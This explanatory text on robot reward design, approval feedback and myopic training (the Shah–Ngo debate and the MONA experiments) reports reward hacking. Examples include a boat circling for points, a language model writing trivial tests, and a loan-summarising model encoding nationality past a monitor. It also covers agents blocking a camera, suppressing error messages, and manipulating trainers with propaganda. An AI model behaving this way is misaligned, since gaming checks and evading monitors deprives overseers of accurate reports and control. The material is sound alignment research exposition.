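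In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) studied what people infer about a learning robot just by watching it. They showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One robot cleaned a room and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table. The viewers' estimates of how much the robots had learned closely followed the robots' actual progress. In their explanations, the viewers discussed the robots' goals, knowledge, decisions and ways of learning. They described decisions as aimed at an expected outcome more often than as random or trial and error.

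In such explanations, people can attribute goals to a robot that its reward doesn't contain. In earlier interviews that Hilpert and colleagues held with nine people, viewers inferred that an agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward didn't include safety. A trainer who believes that the learner already wants to reach the goal has little reason to check whether circling would earn more reward. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that an interface could correct this belief during training, before the trainer creates a loop. Their participants only watched, so the effect of such a correction on the rewards people give remains untested.

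## When training is worth more than writing the controller by hand

Anyone who can program a robot has an alternative to training it, which is to write the controller. For intention rewards, there is a short argument that writing is always the better choice:

1. To score every action, the trainer must know the right action in every situation.
2. Anyone who knows the right action in every situation can write it down as a controller.
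3. Training by intention reward therefore adds nothing.

The lamp robot seems to support this. A trainer who marks commands from the log might use the rule that "veer left" is correct whenever the left reading exceeds the right by more than 10. That rule and a matching one for the other side already form a controller. Loading it onto the robot takes a minute, while training takes many trials and may produce an imperfect copy. The argument doesn't apply to outcome rewards, because a trainer who measures distance doesn't need to know which command is correct.

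### When a scoring program is already a controller

The objection is hard to answer when a program computes the scores. If f(x, u) is the program's score for command u given readings x, then

u(x) = argmax f(x, u)

is a controller. The lamp robot has three commands, so it can run the scoring program three times at each step and send whichever command scores highest. By the program's own standard it never makes a mistake, and training can't improve on that.

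This only works if the scoring program uses information that the robot will have when it operates alone, and can score a command before the robot carries it out. A reward computed from the exact position of every object in a simulator fails the first condition, and an outcome reward fails the second. If a person gives the reward by pressing a button, there is no program to use, and the person would have to stay with the robot for as long as it operates.

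The controller must also have few enough commands to compare. A four-legged robot with 12 motors and ten settings for each has 10¹² possible commands at every step. Scoring a million commands a second, a controller would need more than 11 days to compare them all. A planner can search without scoring every command. *Weights or Skills?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a 2023 system called Language to Rewards, in which a language model writes the reward function and a controller chooses commands by planning ahead in a simulator. This avoids training but requires a simulator that predicts what each command will do.

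### Recognising a good action

A human trainer only has to judge the actions that come up, not know the right action for every situation. The artifact could be at any distance and angle, but Nexi needed fewer than 200 actions to learn the behaviour it learned fastest, because the program extended the trainer's score for each action to similar situations.

A trainer can also recognise a good action without being able to produce one. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, give the example of a four-legged robot that has to trot, moving diagonally opposite legs together. Most people can see whether the robot is trotting or pulling itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag, but very few could write the commands for each leg joint that would make it trot.

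The learner has to produce the behaviour that the trainer can't program by hand, so it must sometimes do something worth rewarding. If the robot never moves in a way that resembles a trot, the trainer's ability to recognise one is useless. Shaping avoids this problem by rewarding rough approximations first. The trainer might begin by rewarding any forward movement, then only movement that uses all four legs, and finally only a trot.

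### Knowing the movement but not the command

"The right action" can also mean different things in the two premises. A trainer may know that the robot should turn towards the lamp, while a controller has to specify which command to send when the readings are 80 and 20. Crossed wires break the link between the turn and the command, but a trainer can know the right turn without knowing the right command even when nothing is faulty. The TurtleBot's trainer, for example, never saw the image features that its controller used.

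Even experts who understand the robot find it hard to turn what they know into a reliable program. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had seven team members write controllers for simulated robot arms that lifted and stacked cubes, wiped up spills and inserted pegs. All seven had at least two years' experience of programming robots, and they could test and debug their programs before the final evaluation. Although it was clear what the robot should do in each task, the finished programs succeeded in 88.5% of attempts on average.

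Debugging is also a way of learning from outcomes. A programmer who runs the robot, sees it miss the cube and adjusts a number is doing by hand some of what a learning algorithm does. Few robot controllers are made by simply writing down what one knows, which is what the objection compares training with.

In Dorigo and Colombetti's work, rewards for basic behaviours such as chasing a light were often not too hard to design. Rewarding the modules that choose between behaviours was difficult, because a series of local decisions about what to reward had to add up to the right behaviour overall. Shalizi, who reviewed the work, still thought that writing an explicit program for the whole behaviour was generally "much, much harder", but gave no measurements of how long either job takes.

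### Learning as translation

Urzelai and colleagues describe learning as translating a specification, the reinforcement program, into a controller, which helps to explain what training adds. Jena and colleagues similarly say that in current systems, reinforcement learning "compiles" a reward into a policy.

For the lamp robot, the specification can be as short as d − d′, the distance gained in a step. From this, learning produces one rule on a correctly wired robot and the opposite rule on a robot with crossed sensor wires. An ordinary compiler can't do this, because it translates a program without testing it in the world. Urzelai and colleagues call the translation done by learning *situated*, because it depends on how the robot and its surroundings interact. The finished controller can therefore reflect facts the trainer didn't know.

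This also explains why the objection works against some rewards and not others. A reward that uses the log to mark commands as right or wrong is already defined in terms of the controller's commands, so training doesn't have to work out which commands achieve a goal. When the reward is for distance, training does have to work that out, including how to use the sensors and motors.

Unlike a compiler, learning does not guarantee that the result meets its specification. The result can also be hard to understand. Urzelai and colleagues warn that controllers with many interacting parts may take a lot of experimental work to make sense of, especially after long training, because learning has fitted them to details that nobody modelled.

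They give three reasons for using learning anyway. It can save designers work. It doesn't require a complete description of the robot's environment and task in advance, which is impossible in practice. It also lets the robot adapt, both to improve its performance and to handle unforeseen changes. The redundancy objection disputes only the saving in work, because even a designer who could write a perfect controller today couldn't account in advance for how a wheel will have worn by next year.

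But they also advise against training everything from scratch. Learning takes a long time, and with many adjustable parameters it may never find a good controller. The designer can easily program some parts of the behaviour from existing knowledge. For certain behaviours, learning may be uneconomical or even dangerous.

### A robot that was partly programmed

Urzelai and colleagues built a controller that mixed the two approaches. Each of its modules outputs a motor command and an activation level, and the module with the highest activation controls the robot for the next tenth of a second. A small neural network in each module sets the module's activation level from sensor readings and signals from the other modules. A genetic algorithm evolved these networks and the connections between modules.

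The Khepera robot, 55 mm across, had to keep moving in its walled pen, avoid the walls and recharge its battery at a metal bar under a lamp. Later the team added a gripper, and the robot had to collect small objects and drop them outside the pen.

| Module | Behaviour | Where the behaviour came from |
|---|---|---|
| Wander | Drive straight ahead | Programmed |
| Obstacle avoidance | Move away from walls | Learned from rewards |
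| Light following | Drive towards the lamp | Programmed |
| Recharge | Stand still until the battery is full | Programmed |
| Object gripping (added later) | Approach, lower the gripper, close it and lift | Programmed, but the robot learned to tell objects from walls |
| Object releasing (added later) | Approach a wall, lower the gripper and let go | Programmed, but the robot learned to tell walls from objects |

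Dorigo's AutonoMouse had learned to approach a light, but this team programmed that behaviour by hand. The pen had only one lamp, so the light sensors showed its direction clearly enough that learning would have added nothing. Here, the practice of people who trained robots for a living matches the redundancy objection.

The team evolved 100 controllers on the real robot for 40 generations, which took about two days. On a scale from 0 to 1, a robot that never recharged could score at most about 0.5. After 25 generations, the best controllers scored above 0.70 and coordinated all four modules properly.

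Training the gripping module was worthwhile because, to write it entirely by hand, a designer would have had to work out which patterns of eight infrared readings mean "wall" and which mean "object". During training, the robot lowered its gripper in front of whatever it had found. The module received +1 if an optical sensor between the gripper's fingers detected something to grasp, and −1 otherwise. The result of each attempt provided the right answer, so the designers didn't need to know it for any pattern of readings.

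The team kept the parts that had already evolved and continued from the 40th generation. About 15 generations later, the best controllers could do the whole task. In a test with eight real objects, the best controller of the final generation picked up five and released them outside the pen within 225 actions. It also went to recharge while carrying an object.

Urzelai and colleagues then replaced the 10 mm-wide objects with 25 mm-wide ones. The robot began to confuse objects with walls, and the gripping module's performance fell. The module recovered through the same rewards, with no further evolution and no changes to the other modules. With a hand-written rule for the smaller objects, a programmer would have had to notice the problem and rewrite the rule.

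The team estimated that building in knowledge of the task made adaptation almost ten times faster than in experiments that evolved a controller from scratch. This estimate is rough because it compares separate experiments.

### Two questions for a trained robot

Urzelai and colleagues ask separately whether a robot has failed to learn and whether it has learned the wrong thing, because the two problems need different fixes.

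Suppose the lamp robot gets +1 for each step that brings it closer to the lamp and −1 for each step that takes it further away. If only 55% of its rewards are positive after long training, it hasn't learned what the trainer taught. It may need more trials, a different learning algorithm or better sensors. If 98% are positive but the robot drives over the lamp's cable every time, it has learned what the trainer taught, but the trainer taught the wrong behaviour, and more training would only make it drive over the cable more reliably.

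The robot's reward measures only how well it learned what it was taught. To find out whether the trainer taught the right thing, someone has to compare the robot's behaviour with the intended behaviour, using evidence other than the reward. Urzelai and colleagues say this comparison can be far from trivial in practical applications, and they consider it more fundamental than ordinary software testing.

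A hand-written controller may contain the wrong rule, and the robot will then follow it, but there is no separate risk that the robot fails to learn the rule. Training adds that risk, and has no benefit when a reward for intended behaviour would only teach a rule the trainer could have written by hand.

### Three lamp robots

If the wiring is known and won't change, writing the lamp robot's controller by hand is the best choice. The rule takes two lines, and a few test drives will show whether it works.

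If the trainer knows the goal but not the wiring, training with outcome rewards can produce a rule that suits the robot as built. But training isn't necessary if the only doubt is whether the motor wires are crossed. The programmer can put the lamp on the robot's left, send "veer left" and measure the change in distance to the lamp. If the robot ends up 2 cm closer, the wires are straight, and if it ends up 3 cm farther away, they are crossed. The programmer can then load the right one of two hand-written controllers. Training becomes worthwhile when there are too many possible differences to list, as in a fleet of robots that each have their own mixture of dusty sensors, worn wheels and weak motors.

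The trainer may instead know what good movement looks like but nothing about the robot's internals. Suppose a museum buys a sealed robot and wants it to approach the lamp in a slow curve, so that visitors have time to step aside. A reward for distance gained would favour a straight dash. The museum can't write the controller itself because it doesn't know how the sensors and motors work. But a guide watching the robot can easily approve slow curves and disapprove of dashes, and that feedback on visible behaviour is enough to train it.

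### Language models that write rewards

Writing the reinforcement program also takes skill. Sadikoglu and colleagues cite figures showing that 92% of practitioners tune their rewards by hand and 89% report suboptimal results. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly given this job to language models. In Eureka, the best-known system, a language model reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes several versions of a reward function as short programs. Eureka trains a controller on each version, and the model uses statistics from the training to revise the best one. According to Jena and colleagues, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

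Lee, Subramanian and colleagues argue in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that such statistics leave out too much. In one of their tasks, a simulated humanoid robot has to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package to the target instead, so the success rate didn't reveal the problem. In the terms of Urzelai and colleagues, the robot had learned what it was taught, so the fault was in the reward.

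The Reward Design Agent adds a model that can interpret images. It works as follows:

- The model splits the instruction into subtasks, such as "stand behind the package" and "place both hands on it".
- It writes several reward functions, each a weighted sum of terms for the subtasks.
- Reinforcement learning trains a controller on each reward function in simulation.
- The model watches recordings of the result, scores each subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains any failure.
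- It picks the best reward function, makes the subtask descriptions more precise where necessary and rewrites the code. The cycle runs five times.

In one cycle, the robot leaned on the package and pushed it with its torso. The model traced this to a reward for forward motion that outweighed the reward for touching the package with both hands. It therefore multiplied the reward for forward motion by

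min(c_left, c_right)

where c_left and c_right measure each hand's contact with the package. If either hand was off the package, moving it forward now earned nothing. The original reward had mostly scored the result, and the revised one also scored the movement that produced it.

Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. *Success* means the robot reached the goal. *Alignment* is how well the robot followed the instruction, as rated from 0 to 1 by a separate language model that watched recordings.

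| Who wrote the reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| People | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

A reward given only for success did much worse on the tabletop tasks, with a success rate of 0.17, probably because the robots rarely reached the goal by chance. On the package task, the Reward Design Agent reached a 100% success rate early, when alignment was only 0.30. Stopping then would have kept the robot that pushed with its torso. Later revisions raised alignment to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward.

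Watching the recordings accounted for most of the improvement in alignment. In tests on two tasks, adding this step to a version of Eureka that reused its best controller raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Splitting the instruction into subtasks raised alignment only slightly further, to 0.84, but raised success from 0.83 to 1.0.

Some of the Reward Design Agent's lead over Eureka in alignment scores may come from optimising for the kind of judge that grades it. The agent chooses its rewards using a language model's assessment of recordings, and another language model then grades it on recordings. ROOT, a similar system that keeps a record of every reward it has tried, provides a partial check with human judges. A video model gave it an average rating of 4.14 out of 5, against 3.56 for the best of five other methods, but people preferred its robots in 51% to 63% of direct comparisons, a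 much less decisive advantage.

Different measures of the target behaviour can also disagree. When Sadikoglu and colleagues asked for a sideways crab crawl, ROOT scored 4.44 with the video model and a rival method scored 2.72. On a measure based on which feet touched the ground, the rival scored higher, by about 65% to 48%, although the rival's score varied widely between runs. Even with an automated reward, somebody still has to judge whether it teaches the right thing, which here means deciding which measure comes closer to a crab crawl.

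The Reward Design Agent also takes a lot of compute, because every candidate reward needs its own training run. For a tabletop task, it tests four candidates in each of five cycles, with 50 million simulated training steps per candidate, or a billion steps in total. Rewards for different subtasks can also conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged attempts to throw it.

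### Language models that write controllers

If a language model can write a reward function, it may be able to write the controller instead, which brings back the redundancy objection. Fu and colleagues tested 12 language models on the same tasks that human experts had programmed. None matched the experts in a single attempt. The models did best with ready-made functions that handled much of the task, and succeeded less often as the functions became more basic. They improved when they could run a program, read what had gone wrong and try again.

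*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) applies this approach to a real two-armed robot. A newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, writes a program, runs it on the robot and revises it. It can ask a person to guide the arms through a movement, or build a simulation to test an idea. During development, people could reset the scene at most ten times per task, not counting resets for demonstrations. The finished programs then ran without the language model and succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks, including uncapping a bottle and packing shoes.

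One comparison in the paper bears on the claim that whoever knows the right action can write the controller. The task was to plug a charger into a socket. In one version, the language model received demonstrations of the movement, built a simulation and refined its program there. That program never succeeded on the real robot because it couldn't grasp the plug. The simulated camera images were cleaner than the real ones, and the simulation didn't reproduce the real depth sensor's inability to measure at very close range. When the model could test its program on the robot during development and use simulation as needed, the final program succeeded in all 30 trials. Each method had only one development run, so the exact success rates could change with another attempt, but the grasping failure is consistent with these differences between the simulation and the real robot.

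The model that worked only in simulation had been exposed to the right movements but lacked a fact about the sensor. The model that worked with the robot could discover such facts by rewriting its program after each failure, without reinforcement learning. A written controller can therefore adapt to details nobody modelled, an advantage that Urzelai and colleagues associated with learning. People can also still read and edit it.

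The eight tasks suited this approach because the robot's arms were fixed in place and the program could call existing functions for perception and motion. A trotting robot has to coordinate all its legs while keeping its balance. For such gaits, ROOT still has its language model write the reward and trains the controller with reinforcement learning.

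## Judging actions by predicted or by actual consequences

Someone training a robot to trot can see within seconds whether it stays upright. When an AI system negotiates a contract or plans a research project, the effects of a single action may take months to appear. The trainer can wait for those effects or score the action immediately by its predicted effects. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, call the second kind of score *approval feedback*. They have disagreed for years about whether using it would make very capable systems safer.

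### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. For each available action, such an agent estimates the rating its human overseer would give after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. TAMER follows much the same rule, but Christiano had far more capable agents in mind. He contrasted approval-directed agents with *goal-directed* agents, which choose whatever they expect to produce the best outcome.

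At chess, a goal-directed Arthur plays the moves that win, while an approval-directed Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good. The approval-directed Arthur can therefore play only as well as the weaker player of him and Hugh, but Christiano expected his failures to be milder. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly too, and Hugh can notice and correct it. A capable goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, because Hugh would otherwise change the goal.

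Hugh's ratings still have to reflect how much worse one action is than another. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will collapse. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for taking a detour, so it crosses. Suppose Hugh instead gives 1 for crossing a sound bridge, −1,000 for crossing one that collapses and 0.9 for the detour. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so Arthur takes the detour.

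Arthur also has little reason to tamper with Hugh's ratings. Suppose action X would make Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. Arthur compares the two actions under a single forecast of Hugh's mood, so Y scores 0.1 higher whether or not Arthur expects the ratings to rise. An agent that learns by trial and error from the scores it receives would instead find that X earns 0.1 more than Y, because only X brings the extra 0.2. If the higher ratings last for ten steps, an agent that counts later scores in full gains 1.9 points by choosing X over Y, while one that counts only the immediate score still gains only 0.1.

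### A boat that circled for points

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thinks the main advantage of approval feedback is that small mistakes in it are less likely to lead to disaster. If an outcome reward is slightly wrong, a disastrous plan can earn the highest score. This probably won't happen with approval feedback, because the trainer would have to approve the plan's individual steps.

Shah's example is an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* explains that players earn points by hitting targets along the route and that the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but according to Meigs, a journalist who retold the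 story, it outscored human players by 20%. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based, so it changed which behaviour was best.

A person scoring each action would have disapproved when the boat turned back, so the boat would never have gained by circling. Shah conceded that a person giving ordinary rewards might also have prevented the circling. He claimed that people are better at judging actions than at setting rewards, and cited the COACH experiments as support. But the agent must also be myopic, as Knox and Stone's circling agents showed.

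Shah is more concerned about agents much more capable than the boat. An agent that gets a point for every berry it collects can collect more if it has more land, more money and freedom from interference. These would also help an agent trained on almost any other simple outcome reward. A trainer who scores actions can withhold approval when the agent starts to seize land.

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way the trainer did not want, as the circling boats did. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, current agents often hard-code answers to the automated tests that check their work, or exploit the tests themselves.

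### The trainer must foresee what will work

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training on approval has a major drawback and no clear safety benefit. His first objection is that to score an action before its results are known, the trainer must foresee every useful mechanism the agent is supposed to learn.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, illustrates the drawback of judging actions by their predicted consequences. Its designers could use a simple program that checked who had won. Ngo estimated that they would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merits of each move before rewarding it. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move at first looked like a blunder to top players, who understood how good it was only after the game. A trainer scoring moves by approval would probably have given it a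 low score.

Everyday tasks raise the same difficulty. When an agent sends an email, a myopic trainer has to score it before seeing the reply. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the trainer can give the email 0 and score the reply when it arrives, and the learning algorithm passes the credit back to the email. Similarly, a trainer can judge a speech better after seeing how the audience reacted than from the draft.

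Shah answered that somebody has to predict the consequences of long plans, because nobody can wait a hundred years to score one action. He would rather the trainer did this than the agent, since nobody can yet be sure that the agent would pick actions by what people consider good. Ngo accepted that feedback on plans lasting years or decades must involve some prediction. But many consequences appear within minutes, and a trainer can easily see the results of long plans in simulation, so Ngo's objection still applies to those tasks.

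### Turning approval into an ordinary reward

Ngo's second objection is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the approval that a trainer gives for action a in situation s. For any such M, there is a reward that teaches a far-sighted agent the same behaviour:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, and the maximum runs over the actions available there. Suppose the trainer gives an action an approval of 10, the best action in the next situation has an approval of 9, and γ is 0.9. The equivalent reward is

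R = 10 − 0.9 × 9 = 1.9

The formula subtracts what the agent can still earn later. In a three-step run with approvals of 10, 9 and 8, the rewards are 1.9, 1.8 and 8. From the first step, their discounted sum is 1.9 + 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.81 × 8 = 10, which equals the approval for the first action.

This works for any M because an action's best possible Q-value is its immediate reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next situation. Ngo put M in place of the Q-value and solved for the reward, R. A far-sighted agent trained on R therefore learns Q-values equal to M, and ranks actions the same way as a myopic agent trained on M.

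The equivalence also works in reverse. A designer can take an outcome reward for collecting berries, calculate the Q-value of each action and use those values as approval. To score well, the myopic agent must still work out which actions lead to the most berries, so it benefits from planning ahead as much as the far-sighted one. Ngo concluded that myopic training doesn't by itself produce an agent that thinks only one step ahead, and Shah agreed.

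He drew a different conclusion from it and saw little reason to convert approval scores into rewards. Approval scores already tell the agent how good each action is. Converting them throws that information away, and the agent has to recover it through credit assignment. The formula has no bearing on which mistakes people make when they write each kind of score, and those mistakes are what matter.

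Another objection is that the conversion can fail when rewards can depend only on states. Suppose the museum's robot can reach a spot by the lamp in one step, by either a slow curve or a dash, and the guide gives the curve 10 and the dash 6. If the reward depends only on where the robot ends up, both actions earn the same now and lead to the same future, so no such reward can reproduce the difference of 4.

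The formula avoids this problem because it contains M(s, a), which is a score for the action. To calculate R, the trainer has to judge the present action and find the best action in the next situation. R is therefore an intention reward in a form that a far-sighted agent can use. Ngo's result shows that myopia alone doesn't make training safe, but it doesn't show that a trainer could replace approval with a measurement of the outcome.

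Even if an agent trained on approval could always be described as maximising some reward, it would not follow that the agent seeks power. An agent that acts at random also maximises some reward, namely one that is highest for whichever action the random draw selects, and the fact that many reward-maximising agents seek power does not show that random agents do. Whether approval encourages dangerous behaviour depends on how the trainer decides what to approve.

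### Plans that sway the trainer

Ngo's third objection is that a trainer who is good enough at foreseeing which long plans are good to reward them can also be swayed by manipulative ones.

He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, so that no single paragraph can do much to influence its trainer. The agent plans a good novel that also contains propaganda in favour of AI. The trainer has to predict the rest of the novel to judge the first paragraph, and so in effect reads the propaganda. If the propaganda persuades the trainer, the trainer scores the first paragraph a little higher and reinforces the planning behind it.

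If the trainer predicts the later paragraphs too roughly for the propaganda to have any effect, Ngo argued, the trainer can't reward other plans that depend on detail either. For example, someone who trains an agent to build a rocket has to know months ahead which nuts and bolts the rocket will need. Ngo thought a forecast was unlikely to be precise enough for rocket parts and still too vague for persuasion.

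He took tampering with the training software less seriously. Myopia does make a difference here, because if an agent could raise its own score at certain moments, a far-sighted agent would steer towards those moments and a myopic one mostly wouldn't. But with basic precautions, an agent is very unlikely to discover such a trick by accident. An agent that finds one probably wanted to tamper already, and by then the training has failed for other reasons.

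Alex Turner, who studies why AI systems might seek power, replied that approval consists of many separate judgements. He compared two agents. One maximises a reward that imperfectly measures whether Turner has a fun day, and it might take over the world to keep that measure high. The other takes the actions that Turner expects to lead to a fun adventure. For the second agent to become dangerous, Turner would have to approve a series of steps that together form a dangerous plan, and no overall score would favour those steps.

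Ngo denied that these judgements are separate. Turner would ask whether each step leads to a fun adventure, so one mistaken forecast could affect every answer. Suppose a harmful plan takes five steps, and the trainer has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each. If the errors are independent, the trainer approves the whole plan once in 100,000 attempts. If they all come from one false belief, the trainer approves it once in ten. Turner's argument fits careless errors, which vary from step to step, but Ngo's fits deception, which is meant to give the trainer a lasting false belief.

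Turner also objected that manipulating a trainer isn't the same as seeking power. Ngo answered that a trainer who wants a competent agent has to approve actions that help it reach valuable states, and gaining power often helps. The trainer could disapprove of power gained in unauthorised ways, but a trainer who can recognise those ways could also penalise them through ordinary rewards.

### Two questions behind the dispute

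Much of the disagreement depends on whether a trainer can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Ngo thinks that, for a competent agent, approval means predicting an action's outcome and rating it, so a trainer might as well rate the real outcome instead. Shah thinks people mostly judge by habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people reject killing one person for organs that would save five, and they don't usually reach that view by comparing outcomes.

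The evidence that trainers readily score actions supports Shah's view for simple tasks. It gives much weaker support for new tasks, because rules of thumb come from experience. A trainer who has never seen a strategy like the agent's can only judge it by predicting its consequences.

The other question is whether the trainer is more capable than the agent. Shah assumed that it is, and relied on methods that would strengthen the trainer as the agent improves. In *iterated amplification*, people and AI systems break a hard judgement into smaller ones. In *debate*, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and each helps the judge to oversee the other. The resulting trainer may be too slow to do the work itself, but it can train a faster agent. Shah conceded that if the agent is more capable than its trainer, myopic training is probably little better than ordinary training. Ngo also assumed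 a more capable trainer, and thought the answer would depend on what happens inside amplification.

### Scoring each action after the episode

Shah suggested a compromise that leaves the trainer with less to predict. The trainer lets the agent finish an *episode* (one complete run), then scores each action separately. If one action was sending an email, the trainer could read the reply before scoring it. Most algorithms already wait until a run ends before learning from it, so this would require few changes. The agent would still be myopic, because each action would be reinforced only by its own score.

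Ngo called this *semi-myopia*. He agreed that it would make training more competitive, but pointed out that it makes manipulation possible again. Suppose the agent's first ten actions deceive the trainer about the situation it reaches at the end. A trainer who judges those actions in hindsight will believe they led to an excellent result and score all ten highly. Ordinary training would have given them the same undeserved credit.

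For example, an agent installing software may be able to suppress error messages. A trainer who scores the command to do this before it runs sees no reason to approve it. After the run, the log is clean and the installation seems to have succeeded, so the same command looks like a harmless part of a good job. Shah accepted that a trainer worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions shouldn't let the agent take that many before judging them.

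### Testing approval with language models

Five years after this exchange, Shah was the senior author of the main experimental test of these ideas. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest

r_MONA = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Rewards from later steps play no part. To train a language model this way, they cut each run into single steps and treat each step as a complete episode.

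They aim to prevent *multi-step* reward hacking, in which an agent can get an undeserved score only by combining two or more steps. In *MONA*, a shorter account with the same main title, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain the idea by separating two sources of foresight. An agent can take the future into account because the trainer did so when setting the reward, or because the algorithm passes later rewards back to earlier actions. They keep only the trainer's foresight.

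In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, solved short Python problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then writing code that had to pass them. A second copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

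Ordinary training and MONA used exactly the same scores. In ordinary training, the step that wrote the tests also received credit when the code passed them, so the model could get more reward by writing easy tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its solution returned the list unchanged, while the MONA model's solution sorted it. Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary training earned more reward, but MONA's code did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

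The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only its summary. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. Without using nationality, the best possible average was therefore

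0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The ordinarily trained model scored well above this, although the monitor found almost nothing. The model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, whom it was supposed to reject, than for Welsh ones. When the experimenters changed only the stated nationality, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

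### A camera that the agent can block

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, tested longer plans in a simple simulated world. An agent on a grid of 16 squares is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Each box earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. A run lasts at most 50 steps, so the extra steps subtract at most half a point, and pushing in both boxes always scores higher than pushing in one.

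Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how valuable each situation was to an agent that pushed in only one box. In the released results, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. MONA also corrected an agent that blocked the camera from the start, so it removes the reward for this trick as well as keeping an agent from discovering it.

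They then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval, one step was enough to learn the task, and at longer horizons the agent blocked the camera again. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did so without hacking. Without approval, agents with short horizons failed to learn the task.

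This test is stronger evidence of safety than of usefulness. The program that gave the approval had already worked out the intended solution, so the designers could have used that solution as the controller. The coding and loan experiments are closer to real use because nobody gave those models the right answer to copy, but their tasks had only two steps.

The researchers also chose tasks in which ordinary training goes wrong. In another environment, they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to rig a series of auctions. The agents tried many ways of colluding, including hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but settled on honest bidding under both ordinary training and MONA, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA helps.

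### Approval that depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tested Ngo's warning about looking at results, and found that myopia doesn't prevent a hack if the approval score already includes the hack's effect. In the loan task, they had a separate, unchanging copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent was still myopic, but it quickly learned to convey nationality through its tone again, because this influenced the copy's decision.

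They list ways to produce approval, from roughly the safest to the least safe:

| Where the approval comes from | What the agent can gain from |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Steps the overseer could build on |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Steps whose value the overseer can see |
| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | Steps those forecasters expect to score well, even if the overseer would object to the reason |
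| The overseer finishes the task and scores the result | Steps that nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | Any hack that works, as in ordinary training |

They expect that the second option will often be the right choice, and it answers part of Ngo's objection about cost. The overseer only needs to see why a step is useful, not to be able to carry out the plan. The agent can explain its reasons first, though this also lets it argue for a bad step.

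A trainer can consider a small part of an action's actual outcome and still keep some of the benefit of judging by predicted consequences. For an agent that uses a computer, Shah recommended letting the overseer see the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This avoids many simple errors and leaves the agent only one step in which to mislead the overseer.

### What approval costs in performance

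MONA agents can outperform the expert whose judgement trains them, but only by a limited amount. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value an expert would get from the next situation, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. In the two-door example used earlier to compare Q-values and advantages, an expert who always takes door A and moves carelessly earns 0. For this expert, door A is worth 0 and door B is worth 0.6, so the MONA agent takes door B and earns 0.6. Ordinary training on an accurate outcome reward would produce an agent that takes door A, moves carefully and earns 1.

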